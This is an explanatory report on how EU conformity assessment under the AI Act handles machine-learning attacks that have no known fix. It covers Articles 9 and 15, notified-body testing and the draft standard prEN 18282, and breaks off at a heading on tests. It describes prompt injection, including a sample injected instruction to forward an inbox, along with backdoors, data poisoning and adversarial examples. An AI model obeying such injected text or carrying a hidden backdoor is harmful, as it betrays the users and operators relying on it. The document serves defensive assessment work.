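# Assessing the security of machine learning systems when no mitigation exists

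## Conformity assessment and security flaws that have no fix

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets the requirements set for it. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, also uses the term for services, processes and people. The requirements can come from a law, a standard or a contract. The definition in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from two European standards bodies, also allows for an assessment that shows a product does not meet its requirements.

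In the European Union, makers of toys, machinery and medical devices must complete a conformity assessment before selling their products. Lawmakers have extended this requirement to some machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Attackers can make these systems fail in ways that engineers cannot reliably prevent, but regulators, standards bodies and test laboratories must still decide whether companies may sell and use them.

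### A bicycle helmet, from requirement to recall

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/425 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) covers bicycle helmets as personal protective equipment. A helmet must absorb enough shock to prevent injury, at least up to the impact energy beyond which it would become too bulky or heavy to wear. This requirement is broad and specifies no drop height or limit value. Lawmakers accepted from the start that some crashes would be too severe for any helmet a cyclist would wear.

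The numbers come from the standard EN 1078. A laboratory straps the helmet to a dummy head and drops it 1.5 metres onto a flat anvil, hitting it at 5.42 metres per second, and 1.06 metres onto a kerb-shaped anvil. As *Evaluating child helmet protection and testing standards* explains, the head's acceleration may not exceed 250 g, or 250 times the acceleration of gravity, in either drop. EN 1078 is a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities take it to meet the requirements the standard covers. Makers may choose another technical solution, but they then have to explain in more detail how the product complies, according to the European Union's business guide *Conformity assessment*.

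The maker then assembles a file with a risk assessment, drawings and test reports, and submits it with a sample helmet to a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products. After studying the file and testing the sample, the notified body can issue a certificate for up to five years, attach conditions to it, or refuse it and give detailed reasons. Once it has the certificate, the maker signs a declaration and puts the CE marking on the helmet. In its *EU Declaration of Conformity for Category II PPE* (2024), for example, the helmet manufacturer Casco takes "sole responsibility" for compliance and lists the standard and the notified body for each model.

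The marking covers only the moment when the product went on sale, so national authorities keep checking afterwards. In one joint campaign, they bought 70 helmets for cyclists and skaters and had a laboratory test them; 11 failed on shock absorption (European Commission, *Personal protective equipment*). In a later campaign, seven of nine child car seats failed their crash tests (European Commission, *EU testing of child car seats reveals multiple failures*, 2026). Sometimes the fault lies in production. Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards (2025) published a recall of certain batches of a mountain-bike helmet because the plastic part that holds the chinstrap could break. Owners could exchange the helmet for the same model from a sound batch.

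Passing a test proves less than buyers may think. *Superior linear and comparable rotational protection of an air-filled helmet* cites a comparison of 30 popular helmets sold in the UK. All of them met EN 1078, yet they differed significantly in how the head moved on impact, especially in the risk from rotation. The drop test measures acceleration in a straight line, so a certificate shows that a helmet passed those drops but not how it performs when the head rotates.

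### Who does the assessing

Sunglasses carry so little risk that their maker can assess them alone. A notified body must examine a helmet's design, and for a climbing harness the outside checks continue during production (EU Textiles Ecosystem Platform, *EU Personal protective equipment (PPE) Regulation*, 2025). Standards writers call the maker the first party, the buyer or user the second party, and an independent body the third party. *Conformity Assessment for High-Risk AI system providers* (Tantar, 2026) applies the same terms to AI. The word "assessor" covers anyone who carries out the assessment, including the maker's own staff.

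Self-assessment is cheaper and quicker, and the person who decides knows the product well but also has a reason to approve it. This matters for AI because most of the uses that the EU AI Act lists as high-risk go through self-assessment, with biometric systems the exception (*AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a red team as a group of evaluators who search a system for vulnerabilities, limitations and ways to misuse it, and who can tailor their inputs to that system. A test laboratory may use the same techniques, but its purpose is to judge whether a product meets a stated requirement, while a research red team aims to improve the product. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) holds that organisations need not address every risk their red teamers find. A notified body, however, must refuse the certificate if the product misses a requirement.

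A red team's failure to find flaws does not show that the risk is low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that teams with limited access or resources often miss bugs, and the results depend on the make-up of the team, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) quotes a passage in which the AI company Anthropic calls red teaming a "qualitative approach" that can prepare the way for automated, quantitative tests. A red team's findings therefore mostly help an assessor choose which attack to measure. Someone still has to set the number of attempts and the pass mark.

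### What changes when the product is a trained model

If a payroll program shows everyone's salary to everyone because a programmer forgot a permission check, a colleague can find the place in the code, add the check and run the tests again. A trained model has no single place in which to fix a flaw, because its behaviour comes from all its weights together. These are millions or billions of numbers that an algorithm adjusts during training until the outputs match the examples. Developers can retrain the model on further examples to remove a weakness, but retraining shifts many weights at once and may change other behaviour, so the assessor has to start testing again.

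Nobody can test a machine learning model on every input, but the same is true of ordinary software. According to CEN-CENELEC's report, notified bodies for medical devices long insisted on inspecting how a manufacturer developed its software and monitored it after sale, because exhaustive tests of software are impossible. In ordinary code, a tester can see the branches and try a value on each side of every one. A trained model gives no such guide. A colour image of only 224 by 224 pixels has more than 10<sup>362,000</sup> possible versions, and a tester cannot read from the weights which of them the model will treat alike. The model can recognise one picture and get wrong a second that looks identical to a person. An assessor can therefore use a high score on a test set to judge how the model handles similar inputs, but can learn little from it about inputs that an attacker picks.

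Recalls also work differently, because the owner of a faulty helmet could swap it for one from a sound batch, but every copy of a trained model has the same weights and the same weakness.

### The attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy of attacks compiled for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's summary, it covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive systems, and adds misuse attacks for generative systems.

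An adversarial example, the main form of evasion, is an input that an attacker has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. NIST illustrated an earlier edition of the taxonomy with stray road markings that could send a driverless car into oncoming traffic. The attacker needs access only to something the model will process, not to the model itself.

In a prompt injection, an attacker supplies text that a language model treats as an instruction. The model receives its operator's instructions and the material to be processed as one stream of text, with no reliable separation between them. An assistant that summarises e-mail may therefore follow an instruction contained in a message, such as "forward this inbox to the following address".

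Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves. It can create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare word or a sticker in a photograph. Without the trigger the model performs normally, so an ordinary accuracy test will not expose the backdoor.

Attackers can extract confidential data by querying a model. Models memorise parts of their training data, and an attacker with the right queries can recover a passage or find out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. With language models, attackers also try to extract the operator's hidden instructions and any private documents the model can access.

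The AI Act's cybersecurity article, quoted in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), lists data poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks, but not prompt injection.

### What "no mitigation" means

When NIST announced the earlier edition of its taxonomy, it warned that developers had no foolproof defence against such attacks. People who repeat this warning can mean four different things:

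- Nobody knows any measure. A researcher publishes a new attack in the morning, and by evening no one has proposed a defence.
- Measures exist but fail against adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed against the particular defence under test. A filter catches every prompt injection on a published list, then misses the same instruction in fresh wording.
- A proof limits what any measure can do. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor that no practical test of the model's answers will reveal.
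- No measure works in the model, but one works around it. An e-mail assistant still obeys injected instructions, but it cannot send anything until a person confirms.

The confirmation step is a compensating measure, a safeguard outside the model that limits the likelihood or damage of an attack the model cannot resist. The underlying risk stays unmitigated because no known measure removes or reliably reduces it inside the model. One attack can fit several of these descriptions. Prompt injection is an example, because filters fail against adaptive attackers but confirmation steps still help.

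The distinction changes what an assessor should do. If no measure is known, the assessor has no defence to inspect, but can still run the attack and count how often it succeeds. If defences fail against adaptive attacks, a test with a fixed list of old attacks will overstate how well a defence works, so the assessor should ask who attacked it and whether they knew how it worked. An impossibility proof rules out a better detector, but only under the proof's assumptions. The backdoor result, for example, concerns tests of a finished model, and a buyer can still check who trained the model and on what data. If security depends on a compensating measure, the assessor has to examine the whole system. Passing the check then shows that the confirmation step works, but not that the model resists injection.

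### Risk before measures, residual risk and the decision

Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and Tantar gives both as elements of the risk assessment that AI providers must document. Suppose a car park's gate opens when a camera recognises a resident's number plate, and people try to fool the camera with doctored plates 500 times a year. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, is 40 per cent, and each free stay costs the owner €20. The risk before any measures is 500 × 0.4 × €20, or €4,000 a year. The owner then hires an attendant who turns away three of every four cars that fool the camera. The camera's attack success rate is still 40 per cent, but the risk falls to €1,000 a year. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains after all measures.

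Severity can outweigh every other factor in the calculation. If the same camera, with the same 40 per cent figure, controlled the gate of a chemical plant, letting in one wrong car might matter more than years of free parking.

The 500 is the least certain figure. The researchers who tested the air-filled helmet could take their impact angles and speeds from real cycling accidents because where a helmet hits a kerb does not depend on where the helmet is weakest. Attackers, however, look for weak spots, and they try more often once a method becomes public and cheap to use. A laboratory can measure how often an attack succeeds under stated conditions, but how often it will be attempted depends on people outside the laboratory, and past frequency is a poor guide to what they will do.

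An assessor who has an estimate of the residual risk can accept the system, accept it with compensating measures, or refuse it. A notified body assessing a helmet has much the same choice, since it can issue a certificate, issue one with conditions, or refuse. In a self-assessment, the provider makes this decision about its own product. No acceptance is final. Under the European Union's rules for protective equipment, for example, notified bodies must follow changes in the state of the art, which in EU standardisation means generally accepted current practice, not the latest research. They must withdraw a certificate if a review finds that it is no longer valid.

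The helmet rules base the required protection on what a wearable helmet can achieve, which engineers know roughly. When an attack on a model has no known mitigation, nobody knows what level of protection is achievable, so an assessor may have measured the risk but have no accepted level to compare it with.

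## The EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirement

Like the rules for helmets, the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets broad requirements and leaves the detail to standards. The security requirement is in *Article 15* of the European Commission's online edition of the Act. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which are those in uses subject to the Act's strictest product requirements. High-risk systems include those used for university admissions, credit checks, recruitment and biometric identification, as well as some AI safety components in medical devices and toys. The provider, the person or organisation that places the system on the market under its own name, must ensure that it reaches an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and performs consistently in these respects throughout its lifecycle.

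No provider has to comply yet. In July 2026, an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028. It left Article 15 and the risk management rules in Article 9 unchanged, but revised some of the rules on who carries out assessments.

### Article 15(5), clause by clause

Suppose a university buys a system that grades scanned, handwritten entrance exams, and candidates discover that faint pencil strokes in the margin raise their scores. An exam with such strokes is an adversarial example. The provider can train the model to ignore known strokes, but candidates keep finding new ones that work.

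Article 15(5) first requires high-risk systems to be resilient when unauthorised third parties exploit vulnerabilities to change what the systems produce, how well they work or how people use them. The candidates may hand in scripts but are not authorised to change how the system marks, so they presumably count as unauthorised third parties. This general duty covers attacks of every kind, including prompt injection, which the Act does not list.

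Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires systems to be resilient to attacks but does not specify how resilient. Article 15(4) requires them to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) infer from this difference that the standard for attacks is slightly lower, perhaps because a provider has more control over faults in its own product than over outsiders. The distinction is awkward for a tester because it can depend on intention, which the test data may not show. If a system marks scanned exams, a coffee stain that changes a mark falls under Article 15(4), while a pencil stroke that a candidate makes to exploit the same weakness falls under Article 15(5).

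The Act also requires technical solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The risks are those to health, safety and fundamental rights, and Nolte and colleagues take the circumstances to be any known or foreseeable ones that may affect cybersecurity. Article 8 adds the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art as considerations. They read "appropriate" as an acknowledgement that complex models cannot withstand every attack, because nobody can foresee all types of attack and attackers adapt to each new defence. A provider therefore does not have to invent a defence that the whole field lacks. The required protection can also vary. An exam-marking system needs more if its mark alone decides who gets a place than if an examiner reads every script anyway.

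The last part deals with AI-specific vulnerabilities. Here the solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five things:

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which is tampering with pre-trained components;
- adversarial examples;
- confidentiality attacks;
- "model flaws".

"Where appropriate" plainly allows a provider to leave out measures that would serve no purpose. For example, a provider that trained its whole model itself has no pre-trained components to protect. But the five verbs weaken any argument by the exam system's provider that, because every known defence fails, no measure against pencil strokes is appropriate. Even if the provider cannot prevent the strokes from working, the system can flag scripts whose machine mark far exceeds the candidate's school grades and send them to an examiner, who corrects the mark.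 The provider can also cap how much the machine mark counts towards the final score.

Nolte and colleagues propose calling a vulnerability AI-specific if it would disappear when rules written by a person replaced the model. The pencil strokes would stop working, whereas a stolen administrator password would still open the system. They find "model flaws" harder to interpret, because machine learning researchers have no such term. Software engineers call a coding error a flaw, but the listed attacks exploit models that work as designed. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading the term as any flaw that lets an attacker exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. A language model's inability to separate instructions from the material it processes would then count as a model flaw.

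They also point out that Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions, while Article 15(4) requires technical and organisational measures. This matters when the model itself has no defence, because the measures that still help are often organisational. For example, software can flag a suspicious script, but the university has to employ the examiner who re-marks it. Providers may have to take organisational measures anyway, because cybersecurity ordinarily includes them, but the text is unclear on this. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must take organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions. The scope of *prEN 18282*, the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, covers both technical and organisational measures.

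None of these clauses contains a number. Article 15(2) directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but does not mention cybersecurity. The nearest thing to a pass mark is in the European Commission's *Article 9*, which requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The exam provider might decide that no more than 2 in 100 doctored scripts may gain a grade. An assessor can check that the provider set this limit before testing, that the attacks were serious attempts, and that the results did not exceed it. Deciding whether 2 in 100 is low enough for an entrance exam still requires judgement.

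### A weak model in a secure system

In the European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), Henrik Junklewitz and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, set out four principles for meeting the requirement:

1. It applies to the AI system as a whole. A model is an essential component, but is not a system on its own.
2. The provider needs a security risk assessment that takes the system's design into account, identifies the risks and leads to the necessary measures.
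3. Security takes an integrated and continuous effort that combines proven cybersecurity practice with controls specific to AI.
4. The state of the art for securing AI models has limits.

They conclude that a system can comply despite a weak model, as long as measures elsewhere effectively mitigate the risks. The exam system could comply because of its flags and its examiners, even though the pencil strokes still fool the model. *Recital 76* of the Act, which is non-binding, supports this conclusion by stating that providers should also take account of the underlying computer infrastructure when they choose security controls.

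The Joint Research Centre's researchers add that other measures may not always suffice, and that some high-risk systems using emerging AI technologies may be unable to comply at all. This might happen because a compensating measure needs a source of information other than the model, and time to use it. Examiners have the script in front of them and several weeks to read it. By contrast, a system that ranks emergency calls by urgency no longer saves any time if an operator has to listen to every call to check the ranking, but if nobody checks, a manipulated ranking takes effect at once.

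Nolte and colleagues disagree with the Joint Research Centre's researchers on one point. The researchers write that the requirement does not apply directly to internal components, but Nolte and colleagues hold that assessors must examine each component and then combine the results, because Article 15(5) names training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model separately. In practice an assessor needs to examine both the components and the whole system. Measuring how many doctored scripts get past the model is necessary to know how many the examiners have to catch, but a poor result for the model does not by itself mean that the system fails the requirement.

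The 2023 report interprets the Commission's proposal, not the final law. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2024), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, the proposal required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development, regardless of cost. The final text requires this only as far as technically feasible. Article 15 still applies the cybersecurity requirement to systems, so the report's finding about weak models still holds. Its warning that some systems may be unable to comply should be rechecked against the final Article 9.

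### Does a risk without a mitigation still count?

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system, a process of identifying risks, taking measures and testing that continues for as long as the AI system exists. Four provisions pull in different directions when nobody has a defence against an attack:

- Under Article 9(2), the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An attack that researchers have published is a known risk.
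- Article 9(3) restricts "the risks referred to in this Article" to those that the provider may reasonably mitigate or eliminate by developing or designing the system, or by supplying adequate technical information.
- Under Article 9(5), the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be acceptable.
- Article 15(5) requires resilience and has no exception for attacks without a defence.

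The wording of Article 9 supports excluding risks that nobody can reasonably mitigate, as some providers will want to do, but this reading has perverse consequences. The restriction in Article 9(3) covers the whole article, including the rule on residual risk. If nobody can reasonably do anything about the pencil strokes, Article 9 does not apply to them, and the provider need not show that the risk is acceptable. This is sensible insofar as lawmakers can ask designers only for what designers can do. However, a provider would then have to reduce the risk from an attack with a partly effective defence to an acceptable level, but could ignore an attack with no defence at all. Article 9(5) also requires control measures, where appropriate, for risks that the provider cannot eliminate, which shows that lawmakers did not want to exclude all such risks.

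The opposite conclusion is that such a risk bars the product from sale. A candidate who loses a place to a cheat suffers the same harm whether or not anyone could have prevented the cheating. Article 9(5) covers the overall residual risk, and nothing in Article 15 corresponds to the restriction in Article 9(3). On this reading, the provider may not sell the system if the attack leaves an unacceptable risk or the system is not resilient. This fits the Act's purpose of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, as well as the Joint Research Centre's warning. Taken strictly, though, it would keep almost every image classifier out of high-risk uses, since researchers can find adversarial examples for practically all of them. Lawmakers listed adversarial examples in Article 15, so they evidently expected such systems to be on the market.

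A close reading of Article 9(3) resolves much of the conflict. The article covers risks that can reasonably be mitigated through the design of the system, not just the model, or through technical information. A re-marking step is part of the system's design, and an instruction never to admit a candidate on the machine's mark alone is technical information. A provider can therefore usually still mitigate a risk that nobody can reduce inside the model, and that risk stays within Article 9. Article 9(3) excludes only risks that neither the rest of the system nor a warning to the user would reasonably reduce, and Article 15 continues to apply even to those.

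Nolte and colleagues reach a compatible position from Articles 8, 9 and 15. The provider's measures need not eliminate every risk, but the overall residual risk must be acceptable. On this view, "appropriate" limits the effort a provider owes, so a provider can take every appropriate measure and still not be allowed to sell the system because the remaining risk is unacceptable.

It is less clear how much remaining harm is acceptable. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* offers an interpretation based on precaution, proportionality and the safety principle "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under ALARP, the person responsible keeps reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. This helps in deciding whether to adopt an effective but expensive defence, but it helps much less when no defence exists, because the risk is then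 already as low as practicable, however high it is. The duty in Article 9(5) to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" has the same limitation. Precaution and proportionality are then needed to judge whether the remaining harm is acceptable, by weighing it against the system's benefits.

Lawmakers have dealt with unreliable safeguards more directly elsewhere in the Act. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably. According to a recital to the amending regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and also demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Following the best current practice is therefore not enough if it does not work. However, the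 prohibition concerns what people do with a system, not attacks on it, and lawmakers added nothing similar to Articles 9 and 15. An assessor who refuses a high-risk system because its defences are useless must therefore base the refusal on the words "acceptable" and "resilient".

The Act is probably best read as requiring the provider to record a risk that has no mitigation, apply whatever helps outside the model, measure the remaining risk and justify it as acceptable. The lack of a mitigation does not automatically bar the product. The provider should be able to meet these requirements for the exam system with examiners, but may not be able to for a ranking of emergency calls that nobody checks. Courts may interpret the Act differently once the rules apply.

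### Who carries out the assessment

Article 9(5) does not specify who decides whether a residual risk is acceptable. That depends on the assessment procedure, which the European Commission's *Article 43* and the 2026 amendments assign by type of system.

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
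| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Education, employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the other uses listed in Annex III | The provider alone |
| AI in medical devices, toys and other products listed in Annex I, Section A | Whoever assesses the product under its own law |
| AI in vehicles, machinery and other products listed in Annex I, Section B | Nobody under the AI Act; the laws for those products apply |

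If a biometric system is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities and the procedure requires a notified body, a market surveillance authority acts as that body.

The exam system falls under education, so its provider assesses it alone. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the relevant annex, lists three steps: the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks the design and development process. No outsider has to repeat the attack tests before the sale. The Commission can extend notified-body checks to these uses, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether enough notified bodies have the capacity.

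In 2026, lawmakers rewrote the rules for AI inside other regulated products. The assessor of the product must now also assess the provider's quality management system under the AI Act, and the Act's provisions on audits apply. Some product laws allow a manufacturer to avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. The manufacturer may still do so, but only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The Commission can limit some of the AI Act's requirements, including Article 15, where the law covering the product protects people at least as well, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Certain systems can also satisfy Article 15 by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements.

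Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, doubt that borrowing procedures from other product laws works well. The four work for Germany's national accreditation body but write in their own name. An AI component in a product counts as high-risk only if the product's own law requires an outside assessment, and lawmakers designed those laws around the hazards of the product. Jacobs and colleagues think the resulting classification does not adequately reflect AI-specific risks, and that some of the procedures may not suit AI systems. This matters for security because whether a toy needs an outside assessment depends on the harm toys can do to children, which is a poor guide to how easily an attacker can manipulate the model inside.

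### What a notified body may see and test

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the powers of a notified body. The body first examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, and as far as its task requires, it also gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if necessary. It may ask the provider for further evidence or tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body must run adequate tests itself.

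A notified body can access the trained model, including its parameters, only if it needs this access to assess conformity, has tried all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and gives reasons for its request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

The tester's level of access to a model affects what a security test can prove. A tester who has the parameters of an image model can compute how a small change to each pixel would shift the output, and use this to find an input that fools the model. A tester who can only submit images and see the outputs has to estimate these effects from many attempts, or build the attack on a similar model and hope that it transfers. If such a tester submits 10,000 doctored photographs to a face recognition system and none succeeds, the system may be resilient, or the tester may have missed the inputs that work. An attacker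 who has stolen or reconstructed the model would not have this limitation.

A single clearly successful attack proves the weakness, no matter how little access the tester had. A notified body can therefore refuse a certificate on the basis of queries alone, but it needs more than queries to issue one with confidence. If its attacks fail, it can argue that it needs the parameters to tell whether the model is strong or the search was weak. Annex VII does not specify how many failed attempts exhaust the "other reasonable means", so notified bodies and providers may well disagree.

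A provider that has built its system on another company's model may not have the parameters to hand over. The amended Article 25 requires the provider and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must also tell the company about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing, unless the original provider has clearly ruled out such a use.

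After examining the system, the notified body decides whether to issue a certificate, much as it does for physical products such as helmets. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again. The notified body later carries out periodic audits and may test certified systems again. The provider must also report any planned change that could affect compliance, so that the notified body can decide whether the change requires a new assessment. A provider that retrains its model in response to a newly published attack therefore has to wait for that decision, while attackers can use the published method immediately.

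All this requires notified bodies with the right staff. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are late appointing the authorities that designate bodies for AI-enabled medical devices. In the meantime, the amending regulation lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also examine the AI in those products, provided that an authority has checked the bodies against certain requirements of the AI Act. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

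The regulation also introduces codes that show which AI systems a notified body may assess. One group of codes refers to product laws and another to biometric uses, such as remote identification and emotion recognition. The rest refer to technologies, including image and video processing, generative AI, and emerging technologies such as AI agents. No code covers security testing, so a client can use the codes to check whether a notified body is competent in image processing, but not whether its staff have ever attacked an image model.

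The Commission's AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment a system needs if the same company or group develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. National authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products built on such models. The AI Office is also responsible for any outside assessments needed for systems in very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission has to entrust this work to notified bodies, so these assessments depend on the same pool of experts.

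### Why the requirement does not apply before December 2027

Lawmakers postponed the requirements for the uses listed in Annex III, such as education, employment and biometrics, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by other EU laws, they moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Systems already on sale are exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements unless it significantly changes the design, in which case the changed system must meet them in full. This may discourage security work. The provider of the exam system could keep its exemption by leaving the pencil-stroke weakness alone, but might lose it by rebuilding the marking process to stop the cheating. Older systems intended for public authorities must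 comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may include the exam system if the university is a public body.

In the recitals of the amending regulation, lawmakers gave two reasons for the delay. Member states had been slow to set up their authorities and assessment arrangements, and the standards were late. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to deliver the standards, including specifications for cybersecurity, by 30 April 2025. Cooley notes that without the delay, companies would have had to demonstrate compliance before the benchmarks were finished. The exam provider would have had to argue from first principles that 2 doctored scripts in 100 is an appropriate level of cybersecurity.

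## The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity

A standard normally turns a legal requirement into instructions that a test laboratory can follow, as EN 1078 does for helmets. Standards writers have had little to put in such instructions for attacks on machine learning. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), written for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reported that standards could not yet fully cover adversarial examples, data poisoning or the measurement of a model's robustness, because researchers were still working out how to defend against these attacks and how to measure robustness. Results from different research groups were often not comparable, so it was not always clear which defences worked under which conditions.

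AI is software, so older standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, can reduce some of its risks. But ISO/IEC 27001 applies to an organisation, not to a particular system. A company can secure its servers and passwords and still sell a model that attackers can fool by altering a few pixels.

The report also found that no standard both adequately covered cybersecurity and described the competence of organisations that audit, certify and test AI systems. Bezombes and colleagues warned that notified bodies without the right skills could make bad assessments and even bias the market. Two laboratories that attack the same model may report success rates of 5 and 60 per cent because one employs better attackers, whereas two that drop the same type of helmet from 1.5 metres should get similar results.

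Three of the report's eight recommendations bear directly on risks without a mitigation:

- Recommendation 2 asks standards bodies for guidance on applying existing software security standards to AI, including defences placed in front of the AI system. They should also monitor and encourage areas where immature technology holds standards back, such as the mitigation of some AI-specific attacks.
- Recommendation 6 calls for research funding, for example for countermeasures against adversarial attacks, and for systematic benchmarks that would make results comparable.
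- Recommendation 7 calls for standards on the tools and competence of those who carry out conformity assessments.

### Why the standard stops at the state of the art

The European Commission first asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023. Two years later, it replaced that request with *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which covers ten areas, including cybersecurity and conformity assessment. For conformity assessment, the new request covers procedures and processes both for providers that assess themselves and for outside bodies that assess them. It does not mention the competence of the people who run the attacks, so it only partly meets ENISA's Recommendation 7.

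Under the request, every standard must reflect the state of the art, meaning accepted good practice and not necessarily research that is still experimental. The legal reason is that the AI Act requires providers to take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account. The practical reason is that attackers may soon break a newly published defence. If that happened to a defence prescribed by a standard, every provider that had installed it would keep the presumption of conformity until someone revised the standard, even though the defence no longer worked.

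If no accepted practice exists for an attack, the standard's writers have no technique to prescribe. The presumption of conformity extends only to requirements that the cited standard covers, and the Commission requires each standard to include an annex listing what it leaves out or covers only in part. For anything left out, the provider bears the burden of proof and has to produce its own evidence that the system complies. A provider whose model has a weakness that nobody can fix therefore has to argue its case from the beginning, instead of pointing to a clause and a test report.

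### From circumstances to measures

The draft standard on cybersecurity is prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). National standards bodies sell it, and the German price starts at €149.80, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The contents, introduction, scope and most of the definitions are free. Only the headings of the operative clauses, 5 to 12, are public, but they show how the draft is organised.

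The provider determines the relevant circumstances (clause 6), identifies AI-specific vulnerabilities (clause 7) and threats (clause 8), determines the risks (clause 9) and then selects measures (clause 10). Suppose a city buys a system that ranks 9,000 applicants for 300 subsidised flats, partly by reading the payslips they upload. The chain might look like this:

- **Circumstances:** anyone can apply, applicants prepare their own payslips, and a low income moves them up the list.
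- **Vulnerability:** faint dots printed on a payslip can make the model read €2,900 as €1,900.
- **Threat:** applicants, or people who sell them doctored payslips, exploit the dots.
- **Risk:** a family in greater need loses a flat to someone who cheated.
- **Measures:** whatever makes this less likely or limits the damage.

CEN-CENELEC intends the chain to feed into the provider's general risk management, not to replace it. A separate draft covers that process.

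The definitions leave some doubt about whose losses count in the fourth step. The draft uses the AI Act's definition of "risk", which is based on harm. It also defines "cybersecurity risk for AI systems" as potential loss or disruption from an incident, with a note that mentions harm "to an organization". A provider that used only the second definition could leave out the family that lost its flat and rate the doctored payslips as a small risk, because the city lets the same 300 flats for the same rent whoever moves in. However, the draft's introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so an assessor has good grounds for rejecting a risk assessment that leaves out the family.

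### Five kinds of measure for five kinds of attack

Clause 10 has 25 headings, one for each pairing of the five threats listed in Article 15 of the AI Act with the Act's five verbs. In the housing system, measures against doctored payslips could fill all five headings for adversarial attacks.

| Kind of measure | Example in the housing system |
|---|---|
| Prevent | The provider trains the model on doctored payslips so that fewer patterns work. |
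| Detect | Software flags payslips that show far less income than the applicant's last tax assessment. |
| Respond | The city freezes a flagged application until a clerk has read the payslip. |
| Resolve | The clerk corrects the income, and the city ranks the applicant again. |
| Control | A clerk reads the payslip of every applicant before the city offers a flat. |

Of these measures, only the training under "Prevent" makes the model itself harder to fool. The draft defines a control as a measure to limit, contain or manage the consequences of an attack over time. A control can be organisational, so the clerk counts as one. If prevention fails, the provider can still take useful measures under the other four headings.

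CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* also defines "mitigation" more broadly than security researchers often do, as limiting any negative consequence of an incident. Under this definition, the clerk's check is a mitigation even though the model still has the weakness. A provider and a researcher could therefore agree on every fact about the system but disagree about whether a mitigation exists.

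The draft also defines terms that the Act does not. A "model flaw" is a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation that is exploited to compromise the system, and it can come from insufficient constraints on the model's behaviour. Nolte and colleagues could not find this term in machine learning research. The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which the Act does not name. However, it covers threats to generative models under a single heading that is not divided into the five kinds of measure. The next clause begins one page later, whereas the headings on adversarial attacks take up about three pages.

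### Tests, acceptance criteria and documentation

Clause 11 has headings for five types of test. For the housing system, they might involve the following work:

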